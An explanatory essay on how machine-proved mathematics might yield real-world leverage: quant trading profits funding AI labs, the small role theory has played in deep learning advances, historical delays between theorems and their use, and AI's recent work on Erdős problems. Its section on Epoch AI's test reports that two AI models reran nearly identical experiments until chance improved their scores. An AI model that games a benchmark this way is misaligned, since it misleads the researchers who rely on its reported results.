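High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative fund, is the clearest case of trading profits turning into technical power. Liang Wenfeng co-founded it in 2015, and it began using AI models to trade in 2016. Wallstreetcn's *从梁文锋到王琛* (2026) recounts that the fund stopped accepting new money after passing 100 billion yuan in 2021, which people in the industry later thought too large for the strategies of the time.

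High-Flyer's funds gained an average of 56.55% in 2025 and 114.35% over five years, according to Huxiu's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026). The five-year figure is about 16.5% a year, which is good but far below Medallion's record. In July 2026, all nine funds with published results lost more than 20%. Many of High-Flyer's funds hold the stocks in a market index and try to beat it, so they fall when the market does.

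Huxiu's *到底是不是量化惹的祸？* (2026) reports that Chinese quantitative funds beat their benchmarks by an average of 16.75% in 2025, but by only 3.11% in the first half of 2026. Many of them had crowded into the same recent winners. When prices fell in July, their automatic loss limits made them sell at the same time, which pushed prices down further.

In 2023 Liang used High-Flyer's profits and computers to start DeepSeek, whose R1 model came close to the best American models in January 2025 and was free to download. High-Flyer already owned large clusters of AI chips for trading and had no outside investors demanding a quick product. That gave Liang real-world leverage, because few other AI researchers had both the money and the freedom to spend it.

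Trading profits were not enough to fund DeepSeek for long. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the company raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June 2026, in its first outside funding round. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan and kept control, but most of the money came from others. By August he was seeking another 50 billion yuan.

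### What a superhuman trader could take

One way to set an upper limit is to start with what the whole industry earned in 2025. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) gives revenues of $114 billion for specialist trading firms and $260.7 billion for banks' trading desks. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn $115B In 2025* puts hedge funds' gains for their investors at $543 billion. Much of that money doesn't come from prediction, since banks earn some of theirs by serving clients and many hedge funds gain simply because markets rise. The shares below are generous guesses.

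| Income in 2025 | Total | Share taken | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist trading firms | $114 billion | all | $114 billion |
| Banks' trading desks | $261 billion | a third | $87 billion |
| Hedge funds' gains for investors | $543 billion | a fifth | $109 billion |
| Sum | $918 billion | | $310 billion |

A more cautious guess is that a superhuman trader would earn about as much as Jane Street, roughly $40 billion a year. The upper estimates therefore range from $40 billion to $310 billion, and even the highest is too small for a machine to quickly come to own the world by trading.

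These totals reflect human ability, and a much better forecaster might find errors nobody exploits today. World stock markets are worth more than $100 trillion, so an average pricing error of 1% would amount to over $1 trillion. A trader correcting that error would capture only part of this sum, because its own orders would move prices toward the right level. Finding such errors would also require knowing which drugs will work and which managers are lying. Research like TCI's can provide some of that knowledge, but a machine prover can't deduce it from past prices.

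Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on data centers and other long-lived assets in 2025, much of it for AI. The cautious estimate is a tenth of that total, and the generous one is about three-quarters. Either sum would be enough to finance a leading AI laboratory, but not to outspend the four companies combined.

Building up the capital would also take about nine years to turn $100 million into $10 billion at Medallion's 66% annual return, assuming no fees or payouts. A large AI company could avoid most of that wait by starting with its own cash or by borrowing, but debt would expose it to the kind of forced sale that ruined Long-Term Capital Management.

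## Asking how far mathematics speeds up AI development

Trading profits can finance an AI laboratory, but a machine prover might help the laboratory more directly by finding better ways to train AI models. The prover's owner could then use the better models for everything else, so the leverage would be indirect but possibly very large. The best evidence on whether this would work is how AI has improved so far.

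Current AI models are neural networks, which are formulas with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures its error (the loss) and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate controls the size of the adjustment. Deep learning means training networks with many layers.

### What theory contributed to the main methods

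Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more optimistic about theory than most, yet they concede that people found today's training methods largely by trial and error. The main steps support them:

| Step | How it came about | Role of theory |
|---|---|---|
| Deep convolutional networks, 2012 | An older design, faster chips and 1.2 million labeled images | A 1989 theorem showed that networks can imitate any continuous function, but not how to train them |
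| Adam, 2014 | A mix of two earlier training methods | The proof that it works was wrong |
| Batch normalization, 2015 | An attempt to make training more stable | The first explanation was wrong |
| Residual connections, 2015 | A response to a puzzling experiment | Came later |
| Transformer, 2017 | An attempt to improve machine translation | Came later and is still incomplete |
| Scaling laws, 2020 | Curves fitted to many training runs | Came later and can't yet predict the curves |

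In a puzzling experiment at Microsoft, a 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one, even on the training examples. The extra layers would have done no harm if they had passed their input along unchanged, but training didn't find that solution. The researchers therefore made each block of layers output x + F(x) instead of F(x), so that a block passes its input x along unchanged if F is zero. This change took a good observation and one line of algebra, and networks with 152 layers then trained well.

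Adam divides each change to a weight by the recent size of that weight's slopes, where a slope measures how fast the loss rises as the weight increases. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published it with a proof that it finds the best answer to a simple class of problems. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found an error in the proof, along with simple problems on which Adam fails. In one example, a single weight must stay between −1 and 1, and its slopes repeat the pattern 3, −1, −1. The slopes add up to +1, so the weight should fall to −1. A version of Adam with a short memory keeps a running average of the squared slopes, 10% old and 90% new, and divides each slope by the square root of that average. Over each cycle it moves the weight by −1.05, +0.76 and +0.97 times the learning rate, a total of +0.68, so the weight climbs to +1, the worst possible value. A longer memory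 fixes this example, but the researchers showed that every usual fixed setting fails on some other problem. They offered a repaired version with a valid proof, but most people kept using the original because it worked about as well on real networks.

Batch normalization rescales the numbers that pass between layers to keep their average and spread steady. Its inventors thought it helped because each layer no longer had to keep adapting to changes in the layers before it. In 2018, researchers at MIT added random shifts after the rescaling, which made the inputs less steady than in an ordinary network. The network still trained about as well as it did without the shifts, so the inventors' explanation did not hold up, even though the method worked.

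Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as networks, data and computing power grow. The first influential version, from OpenAI, implied that ten times the computing power called for a network about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. In 2022 DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons later researchers found for the mistake, including experiments that were too small and a parameter count that left out some of the network's weights. Researchers corrected the mistake by running better experiments and did not need a new theorem.

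### Why classical theory predicted little

Researchers in classical learning theory try to guarantee that a system will do nearly as well on new examples as on its training examples. The guarantee usually depends on how flexible the system is, because a very flexible one can memorize its training examples without learning anything general.

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested how flexible real neural networks are. They took 50,000 small pictures in ten categories, such as cats and trucks, and replaced every label with a random one. A standard network still learned to match every training picture to its random label. It was wrong on 90% of new pictures, the same as guessing. The same network, trained in the same way on the true labels, got about 86% of new pictures right.

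This made the classical guarantees useless for such networks. A bound that depends only on the network's design and the number of examples must hold for both true and random labels. With random labels the gap between training error and test error is 90 percentage points, so the bound must allow at least 90 points with true labels too, where the real gap is about 14. No amount of skill at proving theorems can bring such a bound below 90 points. A useful bound must also depend on the data or on the weights found in training. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed one for a simple digit-recognition task. It guaranteed an error below roughly 20% where the true error was a few percent. This was real progress, but it did not help anyone design a network.

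### Diffusion models and Muon

Mathematics did lead in a few cases. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, began in 2015 with an idea from the physics of gases. Adding a little noise to a picture again and again eventually leaves only noise. Mathematicians had known since 1982 that such a process can be reversed if you know at each stage which small changes would make the picture more probable. A network can learn this through training to predict the noise in noisy pictures. But the first results were poor. Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel made diffusion competitive in 2020, partly by dropping the weights that the theory assigned to different noise levels.

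The training method Muon came out of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each update to a layer's weights is a matrix that is usually large in a few directions and tiny in the rest. Muon evens out these sizes with a decades-old technique that needs only matrix multiplication. In its simplest form, the technique replaces the size x in each direction with 1.5x − 0.5x³, several times over. A size of 1 stays at 1, while 0.1 grows to 0.15, 0.22, 0.33 and so on toward 1. According to *an apple picking model for ai r and d*, Muon cut the contest's training time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The technique came from existing mathematics, but researchers learned from the contest that it was worth using, and Simon and colleagues still list why Muon works so well as an open question.

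### What muP saves

The clearest practical success of theory is muP ("maximal update parametrization"), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks. It addresses the problem that the best learning rate for a small network is often wrong for a large one. Trying several rates on the large network means paying for several large training runs. In one experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best rate shifted about tenfold as the width, the number of units in a layer, rose from 256 to 8,192.

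A tiny network shows why. For an input of 1, let its output be

u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ,

where n is the width and the u's and v's are weights. In the usual setup each u starts at a random value of about 1 in size and each v at about 1/√n. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, which leaves an output of about 1. A training step then adds θ × u to each v, where θ depends on the error and the learning rate. The output changes by

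θ(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²) ≈ θn,

because squares are never negative and can't cancel. If θ is 0.01, the output changes by 1 at width 100 and by 100 at width 10,000. A learning rate that suits the narrow network wrecks the wide one. Under muP, the learning rate for the v's is divided by n, so the change is about θ at every width, and similar rules cover the rest of the network. Engineers can then find good settings on a small network and copy them to the large one.

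*Tensor Programs V* reports choosing the settings for a model with 6.7 billion weights by running trials on a model with 40 million. The large model then beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model once. Training the small model on the same data takes about 1/168 as much compute as training the large one, so the search budget was enough for about 12 full-length trials, or many more short ones.

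The theory behind muP is weaker than this success suggests. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) points out that the theory assumes the width far exceeds the number of training steps, when the reverse is true in real training. The first proof that the best learning rate carries over, in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), covers only linear networks, which are much simpler than real ones. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that muP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, the stabilizing effect comes from weight decay, a separate technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

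muP reduces tuning but doesn't always give a better model. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), the best learning rate varied across model sizes by a factor of 2 with muP and a factor of 5 without it, but the ordinary setup had a lower loss at every size.

### Where training efficiency came from

By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which changes were responsible by removing them one at a time from small models. Most changes had cut computation by less than a factor of 2, and AlphaEvolve's 1% reduction in Gemini's training time is smaller still. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9 because the improvements overlap.

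Two changes mattered much more, and their value grew with the amount of computation. Replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with transformers contributed a factor of about 352 at the scale of 2023. Correcting the first scaling law contributed 3.7, and everything else together 2.6. These multiply to about 3,400, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. The trend is more reliable than that figure, because the transformer's advantage was already growing within the range tested.

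Better data explains some of what is missing. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of yearly public recipes and yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues, because the transformer was already two years old in 2019. Patel and Han add that small models benefit unusually much from clean data, and that much research on model design went into making huge training runs possible.

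None of these gains began with a hard theorem. For example, people improved the data by training a program to predict which web pages would make a model better, then checking whether those pages did.

### Whether a theory of deep learning is forming

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. Like physics, it would predict averages and overall trends instead of giving worst-case guarantees. One of their best examples concerns sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss. If the loss is shaped like a bowl with sharpness s, a training step with learning rate η multiplies the weight's displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.1, a sharpness of 15 gives −0.5, so the weight overshoots the bottom but ends up closer to it. A sharpness of 25 gives −1.5, so each step takes the weight further away. The boundary is at s = 2/η,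 here 20. When researchers train networks using all the data at every step, sharpness typically rises to this boundary and stays there. Theorists can explain fairly precisely why it stops there, but not why it rises in real networks.

That is understanding, but it hasn't made anyone's model much better. Simon and colleagues hope to solve ten larger problems within a decade, including how to predict scaling laws in advance and what makes a good training method. They wrote in April 2026, before the most impressive results from machine provers, so their estimate of a decade may be too long. But one of the ten problems is to find a mathematical description of natural data such as text and pictures, and a prover can't start until somebody has written that description.

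AI researchers can also make progress without a theory. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they can train a system directly to do well on a measure of success, whereas practical and ethical limits prevent medical researchers from working that way. AI capabilities therefore tend to advance faster than understanding.

### Patel's argument and Epoch AI's test

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, treats this weakness of theory as a reason to expect rapid progress. Machine provers are best at well-defined problems, and mathematicians care at least as much about new concepts, but AI companies mainly care whether a method works. Patel says deep learning has needed little new theory, so persistence and a talent for combining known ideas should be enough. One of his examples is the transformer, whose main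 component, attention, was already familiar. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the design two years earlier.

If Patel is right, proving theorems does little to speed up AI development, but success in mathematics is evidence that AI can search well when it can check its answers. AI would then use the same skill to improve AI through experiments. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most.

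Some evidence from inside the companies supports Patel. Anthropic reported that by August Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of the company's code. The measure has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, but the figures alone don't show how much of that acceleration came from AI systems doing research rather than from more computing power or better data.

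The research group Epoch AI tested the claim more directly. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and asked them for a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their techniques with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for slower training. Fable's technique didn't help.

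Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. As with useless trading rules, enough attempts will make a bad method look good. If a method's score typically varies by 1 point from run to run, the best of 20 runs will score about 1.9 points above average.

The test used only one task, and the human method was a published success from a field in which many attempts fail, so an average human team with the same budget might also have done badly. Newer models have appeared since, but the two that Epoch AI tried couldn't fully match the method even though they already knew it, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies and warns that most tests cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

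Critics also told Patel that choosing what to measure is most of the work. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research already has good measures, such as the loss on text the model hasn't seen. This measure is useful but incomplete. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for overall ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after the initial training.

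Forecasters still disagree widely about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In a November debate that Patel (2026) introduces in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave this about a 20% chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

### Whether experiments and computing power set the pace

Suppose a research project spends 20% of its time on thinking and programming and 80% on running experiments. An AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would finish the project only 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. If it also chose experiments so well that nine out of ten became unnecessary, the project would take 8% of the original time, a speedup of 12.5. Mathematics would therefore help most by replacing experiments, as muP does.

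Experiments are especially expensive for methods that work only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. A laboratory that tests ideas at the smaller size might discard the design, and testing it at the larger size takes 100,000 times as much computation. A theory that predicted the larger gain from the smaller run would be worth far more to an AI company than most famous theorems. Such a theory would also need the missing description of natural data.

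A better method helps only if there is enough computing power to use it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme model in which better algorithms stop helping once they get too far ahead of the available computing power. Davidson thinks the actual slowdown is probably small, because companies seem to measure their progress every few months against recent methods, at close to current scale. This is a guess about unpublished practices, and Davidson asks the companies to release the data that would settle it.

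If the most valuable methods depend on scale, whoever already has the most chips gains the most from them. A rival that learned a secret method but had a hundredth of the computing power would gain much less from it.

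## Estimating the delay between a theorem and its use

Even a useful theorem gives nobody leverage until someone turns it into something that works. This has taken anywhere from about a year to more than two centuries.

| Mathematics | First important use | Wait | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's theorem on remainders, 1763 | RSA encryption, 1977 | 214 years | Computers, and strangers who needed to exchange secrets |
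| Boole's algebra of logic, 1847 | Shannon's method for designing switching circuits, 1937 | 90 years | Complicated circuits, and engineers who knew logic |
| Riemann's geometry of curved spaces, 1854 | General relativity, 1915 | 61 years | A physical theory that needed it |
| Radon transform, 1917 | First CT scan of a patient, 1971 | 54 years | Computers, and anyone in medicine who knew the formula |
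| Low-density parity-check codes, about 1960 | Satellite television, about 2005 | 45 years | Fast, cheap chips |
| Compressed sensing, 2004–06 | Approved MRI scanners, 2017 | about 12 years | Engineering and approval |
| Linear programming, 1947 | Gasoline blending at refineries, early 1950s | about 5 years | Data and computers |
| Kalman filter, 1960 | Navigation studies for Apollo, 1961 | about 1 year | A version for curved paths |

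The figures depend on what counts as a use. If only a product counts, and not a physical theory like general relativity, the delay after Riemann's lecture was 124 years. It ended in 1978 with the launch of the first satellite for GPS, which needs relativity's corrections.

In the three cases with the shortest delays, somebody was already looking for a solution. George Dantzig invented his method for linear programming while trying to mechanize planning for the US Air Force, and hospitals already wanted faster scans. No one was waiting to apply George Boole's or Bernhard Riemann's work. An assessor should therefore ask whether anyone already has the problem that a new theorem solves.

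Even when a theorem has a customer, its use may have to wait until the necessary machines exist. Robert Gallager devised low-density parity-check codes in his doctoral thesis at MIT. They add check digits to a message, each depending on only a few of the message's digits, which let the receiver find and correct errors. Decoding them took too much computation for the hardware of the 1960s, so a television maker who knew about the codes in 1965 couldn't have used them. Most engineers forgot about them until researchers rediscovered them in the 1990s. The codes are now used in Wi-Fi and 5G phones.

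### From the Radon transform to the CT scanner

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body along many lines and measures how much of each beam the tissue absorbs. Each reading gives the total density along one line. In 1917 the mathematician Johann Radon proved that the totals along all lines through a flat object determine the density at every point, and gave a formula for calculating it.

Suppose a picture has four squares, with densities a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. The rows add up to 3 and 7, and the columns to 4 and 6. Several pictures fit these totals, including (a, b, c, d) = (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 3, 4, 3). One diagonal reading, a + d = 5, rules out all but the first. A useful medical image has thousands of squares and needs thousands of readings, which is too much arithmetic to do by hand for every patient.

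The physicist Allan Cormack ran into the same problem in 1956 at a hospital in Cape Town, where he wanted to help doctors plan radiation treatment. He found no solution in the literature, so he worked out his own and published it in 1963 and 1964, but hardly anyone responded. He didn't learn about Radon's paper until the early 1970s.

Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, started on the problem in 1967 without knowing either man's work. His first experimental machine took nine days to scan an object, and a large computer took another two and a half hours to produce the picture. A London hospital scanned its first patient in October 1971. Radon's theorem contributed almost nothing, because Hounsfield found the densities by a different method.

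For about 40 of the 54 years, no computer could have done the work. Better communication could have saved at most the remaining 15 or so. If someone had shown Cormack the formula in 1956, he would have avoided a long calculation. Showing his own paper to a company that could build a scanner would have helped more.

### Compressed sensing in hospital scanners

MRI scanners collect measurements slowly, and the patient has to lie still. Compressed sensing produces the same image from far fewer measurements. *From Blackboard to Bedside* (Donoho, 2017) explains that when many images fit the data, the method chooses the one with the smallest "Manhattan distance", the sum of the sizes of all its numbers.

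Suppose an image consists of two numbers, x and y, and the only measurement is x + 2y = 4. The pairs (4, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2) all fit, with totals of 4, 3 and 2. The method picks (0, 2) because it has the smallest total. This rule favors images in which most numbers are zero, and real images are close to this once a computer rewrites them as a sum of simple patterns. With a single measurement the choice could easily be wrong, since the true pair might be (4, 0). The theorems show that enough random measurements make such a mistake extremely unlikely. In Donoho's example, 100,000 measurements are enough for an image of a million pixels if only 10,000 of the patterns are present.

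Some researchers had already produced faster scans in special cases, but most of the field didn't know how widely their methods would work. According to Donoho, the theorems removed that uncertainty and persuaded people such as Michael Lustig to work on the method full-time. In 2009 Lustig and his colleagues reported that they had cut typical scans of children from 8 minutes to 70 seconds without making the images less useful for diagnosis. Children who couldn't keep still for 8 minutes could then often be scanned without sedation.

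It took another eight years to get products on sale. Manufacturers had to accept the method, build it into their machines and show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the faster images were as good as the old ones. The FDA approved scanners from Siemens and GE in 2017. Even then, Donoho's son, a neurosurgeon in training, worked at a hospital that had no such scanner and sometimes had to operate without any MRI.

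Donoho had reasons to give the theorems a lot of credit. He helped invent the method, and MSRI (2017), the mathematics institute that helped organize his talk, notes that GE and Siemens license his patents. But the scanners did spread, and the International Mathematical Union's *Mathematics can inspire and help people think clearly* (2018) reports that Philips also used the technology and that some scans had fallen from 6 minutes to 25 seconds.

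Twelve years is also a low estimate of this wait, because Donoho's proof relied on geometry that Harold Ruben and Branko Grünbaum had worked out in the 1960s. Measured from then, the wait was about 50 years. A claim that a new theorem was put to use quickly may leave out the decades since the results it relies on were proved.

### Evidence from patents

Individual cases can't show what is typical. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones looked for a general pattern in nearly 5 million US patents and 32 million scientific papers. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) describes their measure. A paper that a patent cites directly has a distance of 1, a paper cited by that paper has a distance of 2, and so on.

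Of the papers cited at least once, 80% connect to a later patent through such a chain. Direct citations came after about 6 years on average, and indirect links usually took less than 20. Jones concluded that science pays off in "a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years". Patents were less likely to directly cite mathematics than any other field, though it had many indirect links.

The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If five later papers cite each paper, a single theorem has up to 5⁴ = 625 descendants after four steps. A patent probably cites at least one of them, and some citations in the chain may be only courtesies. The finding that mathematics is far from patents is more reliable. *Linking Science and Industry* (2025), a newer study of 117,590 papers in six fields, also puts mathematics last, behind genetics, pharmacology, engineering, biochemistry and physics.

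Patents understate the use of mathematics, however. US law doesn't allow patents on formulas as such, and a company can use an algorithm in its own software without telling anyone. Patents also cite medical research heavily. The National Science Board's *Translation to Impact* (2026) reports that biology and the health sciences received half of all citations from US patents to scientific articles in 2024.

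Estimates of the average wait vary widely. Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) gives the figure in its title for projects that the European Research Council funded from 2007 to 2016. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the UN agency WIPO, puts the average at 10 years for a scientific article to receive its first patent citation. The European figure is lower at least partly because those projects were so recent. A study that follows papers for 15 years would have counted Radon's theorem, which waited 54 years, as unused.

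The same problem makes it hard to tell whether waits are getting shorter. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) looks at 389 physics papers that other scientists ignored for years and then suddenly began to cite. The average wait for a first patent citation was 13.7 years, and it fell by about five years between papers from 1980 and papers from 1994. But when the study appeared, the 1994 papers had had only 22 years to collect a citation and the 1980 papers had had 36, so some of the fall comes from the shorter window. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) found an average gap of 10.5 years in research on how people use computers, and that gap had grown. This trend may be misleading too, because a young field has no old papers to cite at first.

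None of these averages is specific to mathematics. Patents mostly use mathematics through other research, so the typical delay for mathematics is probably longer than 10 years.

### Famous examples and unused theorems

*AI and Mathematics* (2026), an essay by the Oxford mathematician András Juhász in Proofs and Prompts, points out that many results pursued for their beauty later found practical uses. But people remember Boole and Riemann because their work became useful, and histories tend to leave out the thousands of theorems from the 1850s that never did.

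The physics study has a similar weakness, because it included only long-ignored papers that scientists eventually cited often. Patents cited 16% of these papers, compared with about 4% of all papers. *Science quality and the value of inventions* (Poege et al., 2019) found that highly cited papers are far more likely than others to be cited in patents. The higher rate may therefore not mean that neglected work is especially valuable, and it may be a poor guide to papers that are still ignored.

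An assessor should therefore estimate two numbers for a new theorem: the chance p that anyone will ever use it, and the median wait h if someone does. If the chance of a first use is the same every year among theorems that do become useful, the chance of a use within T years is

p × (1 − 2^(−T/h)).

Suppose that p, the chance that a theorem is ever used, is 5%, and that h, the half-life of the delay for theorems that are used, is 20 years. The chance of a use within ten years is then about 1.5%. If we took the 20 years from famous cases and left out p, we would get 29%.

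Famous examples can also lead us to overestimate the delay, because people retell the story of a 214-year gap, while an engineer who proves a small theorem and uses it a few days later rarely tells anyone.

### Military customers

Armed forces have often shortened the wait, because they had urgent problems and could pay to have them solved. In 1943 the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to inspect weapons and supplies with fewer tests. The inspector decides after each item whether to accept the batch, reject it or test another, instead of always testing a fixed number such as 100. This typically halves the number of tests. The US Army was using thousands of inspection plans based on the method by the end of the war, two years later.

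The Air Force also helped remove the main obstacle to linear programming, which was slow calculation. In 1947 clerks with desk calculators tested Dantzig's method by looking for the cheapest adequate diet from 77 foods. The calculation took about 120 person-days. Planning an air force would have been hopeless at that speed, so the Air Force helped pay for some of the first American computers.

The Kalman filter is an example of how much one determined user can do. Rudolf Kalman published it in March 1960 (Song, 2016, *Honoring a legacy algorithm*). Stanley Schmidt of NASA had trouble understanding the paper, but thought the filter could solve the problem of navigating to the Moon. Other electrical engineers had rejected the work, according to SpaceRef.

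The filter combines a prediction with a measurement and gives more weight to the more accurate one. Suppose that the equations of motion put a spacecraft 100 kilometers from a landmark, with a typical error of 2 kilometers, and a sighting gives 103 kilometers, with a typical error of 1. The weights are one over the squares of the errors, ¼ and 1, so the estimate is

(¼ × 100 + 1 × 103) / 1¼ = 102.4 kilometers,

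with a typical error of about 0.9. The computer repeats this at every sighting and needs to store only the latest estimate and its uncertainty, which suited the small computers of the time.

Kalman's method assumed that everything changes along straight lines, but a path to the Moon is curved. Schmidt extended the method to curved paths, and his team had a practical version by the following summer. A version of the filter flew on Apollo 11 in 1969. NASA is a civilian agency, but Apollo was a Cold War project with a deadline. The biographical article *Rudolf E. Kálmán* also lists Navy submarines and cruise missiles among the filter's uses. *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool* (McGee and Schmidt, 1985) calls NASA's application the first "publicly known" one, so an earlier secret one is possible.

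These delays look short partly because they are counted from the theorem, when the problem it solved already existed. The Air Force already needed a way to plan its operations when Dantzig developed the simplex method, whereas Riemann developed his geometry decades before physicists needed it for general relativity. An organization that needs a result also doesn't always use it. GCHQ, for example, invented public-key encryption but did not put it into use.

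### Whether AI shortens the wait

Some of the old causes of delay between a theorem and its use no longer apply, which weakens the historical case that even a flood of new theorems would change little for decades. Claude Shannon had learned Boole's algebra in a philosophy class before he worked on switching circuits, and Albert Einstein learned about Riemann's geometry from a friend, Marcel Grossmann. An AI system that has read both the mathematics and the engineering journals doesn't depend on such chance connections.

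Some evidence suggests that AI can do this kind of search. In October 2025, mathematicians using GPT-5 found published solutions to several Paul Erdős problems that were still marked as open on a widely used list. Matching a theorem to a problem in a factory is harder, because the engineers may describe the problem in completely different words or never have written it down.

An AI system will also propose many matches that don't work, so the cost of testing them matters. Suppose it suggests 10,000 uses for old theorems and one in 1,000 is good. Finding all ten good ones costs $100,000 if a computer can test each use for $10, but $10 billion if each test needs a $1 million laboratory experiment.

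In the formula above, AI could raise p, the share of theorems that anyone ever uses, as well as reduce h, the median wait. Halving h from 20 years to 10 would raise the chance of a use within ten years from 1.5% to 2.5%. Doubling p instead would raise it to 2.9%. Finding uses for neglected mathematics could therefore matter as much as developing each use faster.

AI can also write the engineering code, a job people often had to do without understanding the theorem well. Working through Kalman's paper, which Schmidt struggled with, would probably take an afternoon today. Products that run on existing computers can then spread quickly. WIPO reports that the telegraph and the car each took about four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in nearly every country within days. The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out the five years between the transformer's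 publication and ChatGPT's release, but the difference is still large.

Physical products take much longer to reach use. According to WIPO, genetically modified crops take about 16.5 years on average to go from discovery to approval. Solar panels took more than half a century to reach 1% of their market. A proof can't speed up plant growth or the rate at which power stations wear out.

Policy causes some of this delay. Genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of the cotton fields in the United States but only five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had a simpler approval process. Governments that expect large gains from AI might speed up approvals, but they might slow them down if regulators receive more applications than they can check or if an early product hurts people.

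### A worked estimate

Splitting a delay into stages shows how much AI could save. The table applies this to compressed sensing. The right-hand column is a guess about what would happen if somebody discovered the method today and had a very capable AI system.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| From the main theorems to convincing scans | 3 years (2006–09) | 3 months |
| From convincing scans to approval | 8 years (2009–17) | 4 years |
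| Replacing half of all scanners, if each lasts 12 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Total | 17 years | about 10 years |

The research becomes 12 times faster, but the whole process only 1.7 times faster. Manufacturers could save several more years by upgrading existing scanners instead of replacing them, where the hardware allows it.

A scheduling rule like the one AlphaEvolve wrote for Google's data centers has none of the slow stages. A company can install it on machines it already owns and remove it if something goes wrong, so it could be in use within a few weeks. The wait is generally shortest when whoever has the theorem doesn't need anyone else to approve, buy or install anything. A code-breaker is in that position, as Castryck and Decru were when they broke SIKE.

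## Checking what machine-made mathematics has changed so far

AI systems began contributing regularly to open research problems in the second half of 2025, so by early December 2026 the oldest of these results were little more than a year old. That is long enough to see whether other researchers have used them, but too short for most industrial uses to develop.

### Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website, which by August 2026 had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The site listed a problem as open if nobody had told Bloom of a solution, even if one had been published, and many of AI's early successes came from finding solutions that people had published and forgotten.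 Scientific American reports that AI helped move about 100 problems from open to solved in the months after October 2025, mostly by searching the literature.

Some people mistook such cases for discoveries. On Christmas Day 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to Erdős problem 333, which he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had answered it in a 1977 paper. In January 2026 the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. Tao called the result a milestone, though people did find similar results with similar proofs.

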